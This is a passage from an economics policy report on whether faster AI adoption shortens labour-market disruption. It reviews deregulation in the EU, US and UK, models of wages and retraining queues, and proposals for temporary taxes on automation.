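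European firms' complaints are consistent with this account. Of Eurostat's group, 54% cited a lack of clarity about legal consequences, which a lenient law can cause as easily as a strict one. Ipsos' *Making AI Work for the D9+* (2026), a report on digitally advanced EU countries, blames the overlap between the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and the rules of each sector. Merging duplicate rules and publishing a plain official guide would both help. Repeal might not help if it left firms unsure how courts would apply older laws or whether the next government would bring the rules back.

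This argument has limits. Clear rules don't help a use of AI spread if they prohibit it, and rules that large companies welcome because they build trust may be too expensive for a firm of 12 people to follow.

### What governments have deregulated

The EU's main measure is to delay the AI Act's demanding obligations for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The Parliament and the Council approved the delay in June, and their presidents signed the amending law on 8 July. The AI Council at BCCI noted that on 22 July, 11 days before the deadline, the EU had still not published the law, which it had to do before the law could take effect. Firms preparing to comply could not be certain which dates applied. The delay gives high-risk users more time, but most European firms that avoid AI do so for reasons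 it does not address. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* likewise attributes the lag partly to the AI Act but more to scarce skills and capital.

In the United States, the federal government has tried to remove state AI laws, with mixed results. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so firms have to obey the law until a court or Congress overrides it, and a long lawsuit can keep them uncertain about which rules will apply.

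The laws at issue also do different things. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans, while a 2024 Colorado law dealt with companies that use AI to make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Striking down the California law would not reassure a bank that was nervous about using AI to assess borrowers.

The US government has become stricter about the release of new models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump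 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. A government can evidently promote the use of AI while tightening control over the companies that make it.

Governments can tighten the rules on developing models while loosening the rules on using them, or do the reverse, because the two sets of rules act on different parts of the process. Losing the newest model for three weeks matters a great deal to a software company that depends on it, but much less to most of the small firms that Bianchini and colleagues surveyed. Of the surveyed firms that used AI, 76% relied on simple, off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks, and older models can do that work. Letting robotaxis onto more roads does not require relaxing the rules on building powerful models, including those meant to prevent a catastrophe.

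Releasing new models faster could speed up adoption, since better models may be more reliable and so remove one reason for distrust. But if only 7% of euro area firms make significant use of the AI already on sale, most are probably not waiting for newer models.

Britain's chancellor wants the fastest AI adoption in the G7. The country has relied on existing regulators in each sector and had no general AI law to repeal when it set out its AI plans in 2025. In October 2025 the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products while regulators temporarily relaxed particular rules. That could help in medicine or transport, where permission is the obstacle. A more relevant measure for ordinary offices is probably the government's June 2025 agreement with technology companies to train 7.5 million workers to use AI by 2030.

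## Whether faster adoption ends the disruption sooner

If a government did find a way to speed up adoption, firms would finish installing AI sooner. The disruption would end sooner only if people also finished adjusting sooner, which premise 3 of the argument for speed assumes. One reason to accept that premise is that the middle of the transition may be the worst part, because machines are by then good enough to take people's jobs but not good enough to make anyone much richer, so it would be better to get through that stage quickly.

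### The halfway stage

When a machine takes over a task, the worker who did it loses income, but the product gets cheaper, and customers can spend what they save on other things that people make. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that do the work only slightly more cheaply than the worker did. Such a machine removes as many jobs as an excellent one would, but it saves customers too little to create many new jobs.

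Suppose a firm charges $100 to process an insurance claim, and $60 of that pays a clerk. One machine can do the clerk's work for $57, and another can do it for $3. The table assumes that competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving on to customers, and that two-thirds of what they then spend elsewhere becomes wages.

| | Clerk | So-so machine | Excellent machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the clerk's part | $60 | $57 | $3 |
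| Price of processing a claim | $100 | $97 | $43 |
| Customers' saving | – | $3 | $57 |
| New wages elsewhere | – | $2 | $38 |

The clerk loses $60 of pay with either machine. With the so-so machine, nearly all of that money goes to the machine's supplier, and customers hardly notice the change.

The economist Benjamin Jones makes this case in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, and concludes that workers should hope AI outperforms them by a wide margin. Farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2% now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Thanks to machines, corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4, largely because people still have to process the corn, transport it and stock the shelves. Jones calls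 such tasks bottlenecks and expects pay for them to rise as machines make everything else cheap.

The AI that firms were using in recent studies falls between the two machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which AI raised productivity by 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. If AI lets four clerks do the work of five, the clerks' part of a claim costs $48 instead of $60, so the price falls by at most 12%, before counting what the firm pays for the AI. Agents that can do the whole job alone would probably save more.

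Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model the halfway stage more formally. In their model, some workers compete with AI but can also find jobs helping to build it. Once AI is productive enough to compete with them, their wage has to match its falling price. Their wage keeps falling until AI has taken over all their old work, then rises again with the rest of the economy.

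With the paper's illustrative values, the model's equations imply that these workers' wages fall by about 45% while total output rises by only 10%. Their wages do not return to the old level until AI is six times as productive as it was when it finished displacing them. Anyone who expects a path like this has good reason to want the period of low wages to end quickly.

But in this model, the dip ends when development makes AI better. Adopting so-so machines faster would bring the bad stage on sooner, but it would still last until the machines improved. A country that adopted nothing until the machines were excellent might even skip the stage. Advocates of speed can fairly reply that machines improve partly because people use and pay for them, so somebody has to adopt the so-so ones, but not every country and industry has to do so at once.

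A different model supports rapid adoption more directly. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) consider what happens when a set of tasks suddenly becomes possible to automate but the computers to do them have not yet been built. Wages fall as firms build the computers, because these compete with people still doing those tasks. Once there are enough computers to do all the automatable tasks, everyone works on the remaining ones, and further investment raises wages. Building data centres faster would therefore shorten the period of lower wages, if displaced people could move to the remaining tasks immediately. The model assumes they can, so it leaves out much of the disruption.

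Jones's argument also depends on customers having money to spend, and many customers are workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how competing firms could automate so much that they hurt their own profits. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the job for $30. After the layoff, the worker recovers only 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 of sales. In an industry of ten equal firms, the firm that laid off the worker saves $70 and loses only $3.50 of sales. Every firm faces the same choice, so together they automate nearly twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

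More productive AI makes this problem worse in the model because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but those gains cancel out when all firms automate. The basic version exaggerates the loss by assuming that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the problem persists when they relax that assumption. Even very productive AI may therefore not be enough to end the halfway stage if displaced people are slow to find new income.

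### Wages near full automation

Jones warns that rapid job loss can overwhelm workers and communities, as it did before England's Captain Swing riots of 1830. Jones also warns that if AI eventually does everything better than people, no bottlenecks will remain and nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines. Jones thinks full automation is still far off, but a policy of faster adoption would bring it closer.

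Korinek and Suh's main model shows how wages could rise for years and then collapse. It treats work as many small tasks, with machines taking over steadily harder ones. At first this raises wages, because the economy needs every task done and people are scarce in the ones machines can't yet do. Past a certain point, there are too many people for the few tasks left, and some have to compete with machines. Everyone's wage then drops to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

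If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages in this model grow slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. If machines reach that point within five years, wages collapse after about three. Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both scenarios, but people who live on wages do not share in the gains. Faster automation makes wages collapse sooner, and they then stay low permanently.

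In a third scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years, perhaps most office work, and then progress slows because the remaining tasks are much harder. Wages collapse as in the five-year scenario, but begin to recover around year nine, once the economy has built enough machinery and equipment to make workers scarce again. The recovery has to wait for that investment, so faster adoption would not necessarily end the disruption sooner. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes how automation lowers wages while investment in equipment that helps people work raises them. If automation outpaces that investment, wages can fall even if machines never take over every task.

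The model does not favour slowness in general, however. If some tasks always remain for people, Korinek and Suh's formula for long-run wage growth, with the values they use in their simulations, gives these results:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | None |

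The first row is the paper's "business as usual" case. A country on that path would gain enormously from automating up to nine times faster, but would lose if it went much beyond that. The numbers are not forecasts, since they assume an economy that can grow by 18% a year. The useful result is that faster automation raises wages until it outruns investment, and then lowers them.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, workers' share of national income is higher than the share that would maximise wages. If so, more automation should raise wages in these countries even as it reduces that share. They attribute 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019 to this effect. However, their estimates concern wages in general, and average wages can rise even when displaced workers lose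 all their pay.

If wages eventually fall, governments could slow automation at that point. Korinek and Suh work out the path that would maximise wage growth in the 20-year scenario. Automation follows its natural pace until about year 14 and then slows. Wages keep growing, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. With losses that large, it would make more sense to let automation continue and share the output, if governments could be relied on to share it.

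### One adjustment or several

Advocates of speed can also argue that one large change hurts less than a series of small ones. A translator might retrain to correct AI translations, then find three years later that they no longer need correcting. If the better system had arrived first, the translator would have changed trades once instead of twice. Firms face the same problem when they redesign their procedures around a tool that soon becomes obsolete.

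Each new generation of AI models may require its own adjustment. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. An economy might need five to ten years to absorb a tool like the original ChatGPT, because students spend years at university and firms and governments plan years ahead. If GPT-4 needed a separate adjustment after that, the world would have lost little by waiting until around 2030 for GPT-4.

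That seems too pessimistic, because the effects of both models could spread through the economy over the same years. A firm that first tried AI in 2024 had no reason to begin with the 2022 version, just as countries without landlines could go straight to mobile phones. People therefore have to adjust fewer times than new models are released.

The comparison with mobile phones supports waiting, though. The countries that skipped landlines could do so because they had been slow to install them. A firm that adopts every generation of AI on release goes through the most reorganisations, and its staff may have to retrain for each one. A firm that wants to adjust only once has to wait until the technology settles and then adopt it quickly.

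A single adjustment also has to be larger. Suppose one generation of AI would make 10% of workers change occupation within a year, and the next would make another 4% do so in a later year. If harm rises with the square of the percentage who move, the two separate changes cause 10² + 4² = 116 units of harm, and one combined change causes 14² = 196. Combining them is worthwhile only if it avoids more than 80 units of harm from repeated retraining and reorganisation. It would be worthwhile more often if most of the 4% had already moved once, because the combined change would then involve fewer than 14% of workers.

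### Sudden shocks and political help

Faster adoption could also shorten people's hardship by forcing governments to help them. When the pandemic closed much of the American economy in March 2020, Congress passed a relief act within weeks, worth about $2.2 trillion. It sent payments to most households and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Americans who lost their jobs to imports over the previous decades received much less. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for these workers dating from 1962, reached only a small part of those affected. It stopped certifying new groups of workers in July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

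Sterri and Skjelbred explain in *Automation and Its Discontents* why a gradual loss of jobs might attract little help. New work appears in some places, governments calm the remaining anger with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not keeping up their skills. A rapid shock makes it obvious that many people have the same problem and that it is not their fault, so workers are more likely to organise.

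Sterri and Skjelbred, however, want a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, because they fear that such AI could end humanity. They suggest that people who share this fear might support faster automation in the short run to provoke a backlash. They also point out that policies such as basic income could undermine this strategy, since people who suffer less have less reason to revolt. An advocate of speed who relies on political shock therefore needs suffering bad enough to frighten governments, and could not be sure of stopping the shock at the point where governments offer help. Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy ethically dubious and warn that rapid unemployment could bring an authoritarian government to power.

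The political response might also leave the transition half finished. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, predicts a real backlash in the United States if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI, though it says the threshold is a guess. It expects people to demand bans on AI in particular sectors, a right for workers to refuse automation, and much heavier taxes. If such a ban came while machines were still so-so, people would already have lost jobs and would never get the low prices meant to make up for it.

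The pandemic may be a poor guide. Hardly anyone blamed the unemployed for losing their jobs, most people expected to go back to work, and governments could treat the help as temporary. The extra $600 a week ended after four months. People displaced by AI might need help for decades, and during a boom. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* notes that the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, was possible partly because financiers had suffered too; the owners of AI companies, by contrast, would be doing very well.

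People without work may also find it harder to make governments listen. A strike is effective because employers lose money when nobody does the work, so it has little effect if machines can do it. Governments that depended on their people for taxes and soldiers also had reasons to keep them educated and healthy. People in democracies would still have their votes, but many countries are not democracies. This could be an argument for having the shock early, while most people still have jobs and can bargain. But if automation then continues at the same speed, they have fewer years to turn a promise of support into something a later government cannot easily take away.

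### The moving end point

AI may bring one wave of automation after another rather than a single transition with an end. The capabilities of AI systems were still improving quickly at the end of 2026. Someone who finishes retraining just as AI becomes able to do the new job still faces disruption.

Suppose a new wave begins every six years. Firms take five years to adopt the technology, and people need three more to recover, so each wave causes eight years of disruption and the next begins before that disruption ends. If firms adopted the technology in two years, the disruption would last five years, and people would have one calm year in every six. Faster adoption helps in this example, as its advocates would expect.

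The calm year would disappear, however, if the next wave came after four years instead of six. Faster adoption could bring the next wave sooner, because sales of AI pay for its development. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that AI companies need to release profitable products along the way to persuade investors to fund the next, more expensive systems. The calm year would also disappear if people needed four years to recover because too many were trying to retrain at once, as *Too Fast to Adjust* warns.

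In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects two phases. In the first, AI does particular tasks better than people, and some workers lose their jobs but most of them find others, as in earlier waves of automation. In the second, AI agents can do whole jobs without human help in so many fields that displaced workers have few other jobs to take. Leicht guesses that the phases will be about five years apart, because AI will take time to learn work that is hard to define or involves the physical world, and political resistance will slow its spread.

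Getting through the first phase quickly could give people more time to prepare for the second. They might not use it, because employment would look healthy and predictions of mass unemployment would seem wrong. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes how such a calm could end. In its model of firms that combine people and machines, unemployment can rise gradually as AI improves and then jump when firms that use only machines become the better choice. A government that concluded from the gradual rise that faster adoption was safe could be badly mistaken.

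Expecting another wave can also slow recovery from the present one. People may not bother to retrain if they think AI will take the new job before they are ready for it, which Sterri and Skjelbred call anticipatory helplessness. A three-year nursing course is a reasonable choice for someone who expects to work as a nurse for 20 years, but less so for someone who expects to be replaced after two. Faster adoption could discourage more people from retraining, including some who would have kept the new job.

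In Jackson and Kanik's model, the disruption may never end. If displaced workers can help build AI, their wages eventually recover. If only specialists can build it, the wages of everyone who competes with AI keep falling as it improves, which Jackson and Kanik call an "endless transition". The outcome depends on whether displaced workers can do any of the work the new industry needs, not on how fast firms adopt AI.

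If the number of human tasks is limited, as advocates of speed might argue, the waves must eventually stop, and faster adoption would bring the last one sooner. But the last wave is full automation, when wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. People would then be secure only if they had an income that did not depend on their work. A government could start providing that income well before the last wave, and further waves would then no longer threaten people's living. Faster adoption might make the income easier to afford, but legislators would still have to enact it.

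## What happens when displacement outruns retraining

Few people who lose their jobs to AI could count on a secure income without work, so most would need new jobs. How soon they found them would depend on adjustment capacity, the number of displaced people that training, hiring and support systems can bring back into work in a year. The November 2026 version of *Too Fast to Adjust* examines what happens when displacement exceeds this capacity. It compares two transitions that automate the same amount of work, one in which adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level and one in which it takes 4.4 years.

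### The queue for new work

Adoption in the model follows an S-shaped path, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. If `a` is the share of the eventual automation that firms have already carried out, its yearly rate of growth is:

`growth of a = k × a × (1 − a)`

Here `k` is the speed of adoption, 0.3 on the slow path and 1 on the fast one. Growth is slow at first because `a` is small, and slow at the end because little remains to automate.

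Machines eventually do the work of 35% of the workforce. The model starts when a tenth of that has already happened, so another 31.5% of workers lose their jobs at either speed. Displacement, as a share of the workforce per year, is:

`displacement = 0.35 × k × a × (1 − a)`

Displacement peaks halfway through adoption, when `a × (1 − a)` is one quarter. On the slow path the peak is 0.35 × 0.3 ÷ 4, or 2.6% of the workforce a year. On the fast path it is 0.35 × 1 ÷ 4, or 8.75%. The fast peak also arrives after about two years instead of seven, leaving much less time to prepare.

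Retraining has a ceiling. If `Z` is adjustment capacity and `U` is the number of displaced people still training or looking for work, then:

`people back in work per year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))`

The 1.26 comes from American records of displaced workers who finished a training course and then had a job. It means that someone with no competition for places needs about nine and a half months. As the queue grows, the number returning to work gets closer to `Z` but can never exceed it, so each person waits longer. The main scenario sets `Z` at 2.6% of the workforce a year, which matches peak displacement on the slow path. The equation then gives these waits:

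| People in the queue | People back in work per year | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | Almost nobody | 9.5 months |
| 1% of the workforce | 1.0% of the workforce | 12 months |
| 2% | 1.6% | 15 months |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

This ceiling is a serious problem for premise 3, that faster adoption shortens the transition. At 2.6% a year, bringing 31.5% of the workforce back into work takes at least 12 years, even if firms finish adopting AI on the first day. A country that adopts AI in 4.4 years will still have most of its displaced workers to bring back when adoption is complete. The process can take less than 12 years only if some people give up on returning to work.

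### Why people leave for good

In the model, a person in the queue gets a chance about once every three and a half years to leave the labour force with some support, such as early retirement or disability benefits. People take the chance if leaving is worth more to them than staying in the queue.

Staying is worth less when the queue is long, because the next job is further away. It is also worth less when many retrained people crowd into the same occupations and push down pay there. The full account of the queue is therefore:

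`growth of U = displacement − people back in work − people leaving for good`

The last term is persistent exit, when a displaced worker leaves the labour force for good. This happens to 8% of displaced workers on the slow path and 26% on the fast path. In a workforce of 100 million, that is 2.5 million and 8.2 million people, respectively.

The 8% is an input that Levy Yeyati took from a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers, in which the rate ranged from 4% of those under 35 to 18% of those aged 55 to 67. Only the rise to 26% is a finding, and it depends on how strongly people respond when their prospects get worse. The evidence for that response comes from extensions of unemployment benefit between 2007 and 2011. Ten more weeks of benefit reduced the 9.3% monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would leave the labour force by about half a percentage point. The model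 extrapolates this modest effect to queues far longer than any in the data, so 26% could easily be much too high or too low.

In the earlier formula for total harm, a rise from 8% to 26% corresponds to an exponent of almost exactly 2, which is strongly convex.

Average pay would be a poor guide to how such a transition had gone. By the model's wage equation, pay in the occupations that take in retrained workers ends about 22% below its starting level on the slow path, and only 18% below on the fast one. It ends higher after the fast transition because fewer people are left to compete for the jobs. (Both falls are probably too large, since the model does not let automation elsewhere raise demand for these workers.)

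### The gain that would justify the speed

A faster transition also brings the benefits of AI sooner, which must be weighed against these losses. The break-even gain is the smallest productivity gain that would make up for the faster transition's extra losses. Productivity gain here means the total rise in output per worker between 10% adoption and full adoption, after subtracting the cost of the technology. Both countries eventually get this rise, but the fast one has it for more years.

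If only market output counts, the gain must be at least 12.0% to justify adopting in 4.4 years. About 8.1 percentage points of that offset the work lost when people leave, and 3.8 offset the extra time people spend in the queue.

The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2%, because people who stop working get some value from their time. In an experiment that randomly varied the wages and hours offered to job applicants, applicants valued time out of work at 58% of the pay they gave up. The welfare measure therefore counts only 42% of the loss from each exit, or 3.4 points instead of 8.1. The 3.8 points for time in the queue stay the same because those people are busy training and applying for jobs.

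*Too Fast to Adjust* compares these thresholds with three possible gains from AI. One, 1.4%, is based on the hours that workers say AI saves them. The other two, 4.1% and 9.4%, come from low and high OECD estimates of productivity growth over ten years. A 9.4% gain outweighs the welfare losses from the faster transition at every level of capacity in the paper. Gains of 1.4% and 4.1% are too small to do so at the main scenario's capacity. None of the three reaches the 12.0% threshold for market output.

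The OECD estimates date from 2024, and AI has improved enough since then that even the highest, 9.4%, may be too low. But better AI could also displace more people. If machines eventually do the work of 45% of the workforce instead of 35%, the welfare threshold rises from 7.2% to 9.9%. If the highest estimate grows in the same proportion, it reaches 12.0% and still exceeds the threshold. AI that brings a larger gain for each job it replaces, like the excellent machine in the earlier insurance example, would help the case for speed most.

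The argument for speed does not support halving the time again, from 4.4 years to 2.2. The welfare threshold for that step is 11.0%, and all three estimates are below it.

### When capacity is scarce

One might expect the threshold to rise steadily as capacity shrinks. It rises and then falls:

| Adjustment capacity (share of workforce per year) | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
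|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

With plenty of capacity, the retraining system can handle even a fast transition fairly well. As capacity shrinks, the fast path starts to overwhelm the system while the slow path still works, so the added harm from moving faster grows. With very little capacity, the slow path overwhelms the system too. At a capacity of 1.31%, 24% of displaced workers leave for good on the slow path and 45% on the fast one. Below that, so many people leave at either speed that moving faster adds less harm.

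People in a country with almost no retraining do badly at both speeds, as the bottom row shows. If the country could build more capacity, this would not be a reason to hurry, because slower adoption would start to help them once there were retraining places.

### What one displaced worker costs the others

When a firm replaces a worker, that worker joins a queue, so the others in it wait longer and some give up. *Too Fast to Adjust* estimates that, at the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker costs a total of 2.51 years of average earnings. The worker loses 1.22 years of this, and everyone else in the system loses 1.29. At the paper's figure for average American earnings, $1,420 a week, the loss to others is about $95,000.

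Five years after the peak, displacing one more worker would cost the others only 0.46 years of earnings. Some of that fall comes from discounting, which gives later costs less weight, but most comes from the shorter queue. A firm normally pays none of this cost, so it will automate at the peak for a small private advantage, even where waiting five years would save other people about $61,000.

This cost to others is the best reason in the model to think that a market left alone would move too fast. Doubling capacity cuts it from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31, and halving capacity raises it to 1.85.

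### How far to trust the result

Earlier versions of *Too Fast to Adjust* made a stronger claim. The April 2026 version concluded that the best speed for society is always below the speed the market chooses. In the February version, people in training had the same chance of finishing however long the queue was, and congestion did harm by making them give up. The result also required assuming that lasting exit from the workforce harms society a good deal more than unemployment does. The November version caps retraining itself, gives some value to time outside work, and makes the best speed depend on how much AI raises productivity. This version is more useful for judging the case for speed because its results can support faster adoption.

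The biggest weakness is that nobody has measured adjustment capacity. The 2.6% is a scenario, and for the United States it would mean roughly 4.5 million people a year. The main federal training programme trained about 37,000 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people find new jobs without it, so that figure is a poor guide to the total. The welfare threshold depends at least as much on how much work machines eventually take over. It is 3.8% if they do the work of 25% of the workforce and 9.9% if they do the work of 45%. Changing the value placed on time outside work moves the threshold between 6.1% and 9.5%, and most of the paper's other checks leave it close to 7.2%.

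The calculation counts a dollar lost by a displaced worker the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder. Giving more weight to the worker's loss would raise the threshold.

Other simplifications make faster adoption look worse than it is. The model gives no value to time in the queue beyond the chance of a job, and it treats people who have waited for years as if they had as many working years left as when they joined the queue. It also leaves out worry among people who keep their jobs, which a shorter transition might reduce.

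### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Slower adoption can make sense even without a queue. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers whose income drops when their occupation is automated and partly recovers after they move to another. Such a worker would like to borrow against future income to pay the rent in the meantime, but banks are reluctant to lend to someone between jobs.

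When firms decide how much to automate, they use the market interest rate to compare costs and profits at different dates. That rate reflects the choices of people who can save and borrow freely. To a displaced worker who cannot pay the rent, a dollar this year is worth far more than the interest rate implies. Automation lowers this worker's income early on, and much of the extra output comes later, so firms automate more than they would if they considered the worker's situation.

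The argument is about waste as much as fairness, because Beraja and Zorzi show that, in their basic model, combining a tax on automation with measures that influence how workers move between jobs could make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off.

The result is less clear-cut in their more detailed model, which they fit to the American economy since 1980. The best policy there slows automation so that it takes 22 years to get halfway, instead of 16. This requires a tax that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and disappears by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, for a small net gain of 0.20%.

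The result depends on workers taking a long time to move and being unable to borrow while they do. If either problem went away, so would this reason for a tax. It would also disappear if the workers' losses were permanent, because they would have no better years to borrow against, although a government might still want to help them for reasons of fairness.

Beraja and Zorzi doubt that their argument applies equally to all AI. Robots and automated checkouts tend to replace people with few savings, whereas AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid people who can borrow more easily. A lawyer with a house and savings can get through two years of low income. The argument still seems strong for call-centre staff, who also work with language but earn much less.

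### Temporary taxes on new technology

In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask how a government should respond when a new technology makes almost everyone richer in the end but hurts some workers along the way. In their model, people who stay in a job that a machine can do earn only what the machine costs. If a machine does an hour's work for $20, the worker earns $20 an hour, and a 10% tax on the machine raises that to $22.

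The tax helps most at the start, when many people are still in the affected jobs. As they move elsewhere or retire, it helps fewer of them, so the government should gradually reduce it to zero.

Lehr and Restrepo apply this to the automation of routine work in the United States, such as clerical, sales and factory jobs. The incomes of people who held these jobs in 1985 grew 16% less by 2007 than those of similar workers. The model matches that loss only if workers moved out of the affected jobs slowly, at 2.7% a year. At that rate, leaving retirement aside, about half would still have been there after 25 years.

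The paper's introduction recommends a tax of 7.5% to 10% on the technology from 1985 to 1995. Its detailed results give starting rates from 7% to 16%, depending on whether workers can save, borrow and share risks. Without a tax, automation leaves the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lives and everyone else 8% better off. The tax leaves the affected workers 2 to 4 percentage points better off than they would be without it, and everyone else 1 to 2 points worse off. If workers can save, the best policy holds the technology back almost completely for about five years. This has the same effect as announcing the change in advance, so that people can save and look for other work.

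Lehr and Restrepo's last case shows that the right pace of reform depends on how quickly workers can move. In 1990 Colombia began to open its economy, and within two years it cut its average tariff on manufactured imports from 40% to about 13%. In their model, the best policy would have kept about a quarter of the original protection until 2000. The rapid reform would have been right if 20% of workers in the protected industries could move each year, but Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 3% did.

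Colombia's government had planned a gradual reform. It sped up because it feared that opponents would block a slow reform halfway, and that firms would not reorganise if they doubted the reform would last. The model does not include these risks. If the alternative to a fast reform is an unfinished one, going fast may be better, and supporters of AI deregulation could make the same argument.

Lehr and Restrepo find that a temporary tax on using a technology can help, but slowing progress in the technology itself usually does not. In their model, halving the pace of automation without taxing it lowers welfare by 0.42%. A small tax mainly discourages the uses that save the least money and raises revenue that the government can share out, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no revenue. With the best tax in place, faster progress always increases welfare in the model.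 In this report's terms, their results favour temporarily slower adoption together with fast development. Lehr and Restrepo do not consider technologies that could cause a catastrophe, for which slower development might have other benefits.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, each worker's chance of moving stays the same however many others are trying to move. They mention congestion in retraining as an important further reason for gradual change, and adding it to the model would probably raise the optimal tax.

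### Waiting for a new generation

Some skills transfer poorly to new technology, whatever the pace of adoption. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) attributes differences in how quickly economies adjust to innovations to how specific workers' skills are. If experienced workers can use their skills with the new technology, the economy adjusts quickly. If they cannot, most of the adjustment happens only as young people train for the new work and older people retire.

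Lehr and Restrepo assume that newcomers replace about 2% of the workforce each year. At that rate, filling 30% of all jobs with people trained for the new technology takes around 15 years. Adopting the technology faster would not make trained newcomers arrive sooner. It could also make things worse for a 50-year-old worker, who would face more years in a labour market where their skills are no longer in demand.

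In a later article on AI, Adão and colleagues warn that such a slow transition could increase inequality between generations and delay productivity gains. Making skills easier to transfer is the way to avoid this. If AI tools let a bookkeeper do a different job after a month of practice, experienced workers could adjust quickly, and this reason for going slowly would mostly disappear. It would still matter a great deal if the new jobs required years of study or physical training.

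Age affects the retraining queue too. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, models a workforce in which older people are less likely to finish retraining and more likely to give up. Fast adoption then does more damage in a country with an older workforce than in a younger one with as many training places. But an ageing country also has a reason not to wait, because more of its workers will be close to retirement in ten years. Levy Yeyati finds that adopting earlier can be better than delaying, although the conditions for this are hard to meet with typical figures for rich countries.

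### More capacity or a tax

In all four models, the speed of AI adoption a society can bear depends on how easily people can move to new work. In the November model, doubling retraining capacity from 2.6% to 5.25% of the workforce a year cuts the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%. The OECD's lower estimate of AI's benefits, 4.1%, would then be enough to justify the fast transition. Both people who want faster adoption and people who only want to protect workers therefore have a strong reason to fund training places.

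Training places help most if they exist before the peak. The fast path leaves about two years to create them, and a new college course can easily take longer than that to set up. If capacity grows by 5% a year, the threshold for going from 14.6 years to 4.4 falls to 6.5%. But the threshold for going from 4.4 years to 2.2 rises from 11.0% to 12.2%, probably because such a short transition ends before the extra places can help much.

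Governments do not have to provide all of the retraining capacity. The February version of *Too Fast to Adjust* points out that firms can retrain their own staff for other jobs, which keeps those people out of the queue. It also finds that an economy can adopt AI faster without the same harm if it creates new kinds of work quickly.

A tax on AI would instead reduce the pressure by slowing displacement. There are good arguments against it, including several made by the economists who recommend such taxes.

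The first is that giving money directly to displaced workers would be better, because it would help them without discouraging useful machines. Lehr and Restrepo accept that a government able to do this well would need no tax. They doubt that many governments can, because it is hard to tell who lost income to technology and who lost it for another reason. Direct payments would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of their tax would cost about $19,000 per affected worker, or $1.1 trillion in total.

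Governments would also struggle to tell which technology to tax. They can identify a driverless lorry or an automated checkout, but the same AI subscription may replace one employee and make another more productive, and the firm may not know in advance which it will do. A tax on all AI use would discourage both. Beraja and Zorzi concede that technologies that displace workers are harder to identify when they are algorithms. They suggest the more modest step of temporarily reducing the tax breaks that already favour automation.

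A technology tax that supports wages in declining jobs can also lead people to stay in them. When Lehr and Restrepo include this effect in their model, the government has to remove the tax sooner, and in some versions it should later subsidise the technology to encourage people to move. Either step would be difficult for a politician who had just protected those jobs.

None of these models includes foreign competitors who adopt AI without a tax, and Lehr and Restrepo leave out what firms learn from each other's early experiments. If that learning is valuable, adoption may be too slow even without a tax, and the case for subsidizing it would offset part of the case for taxing it.

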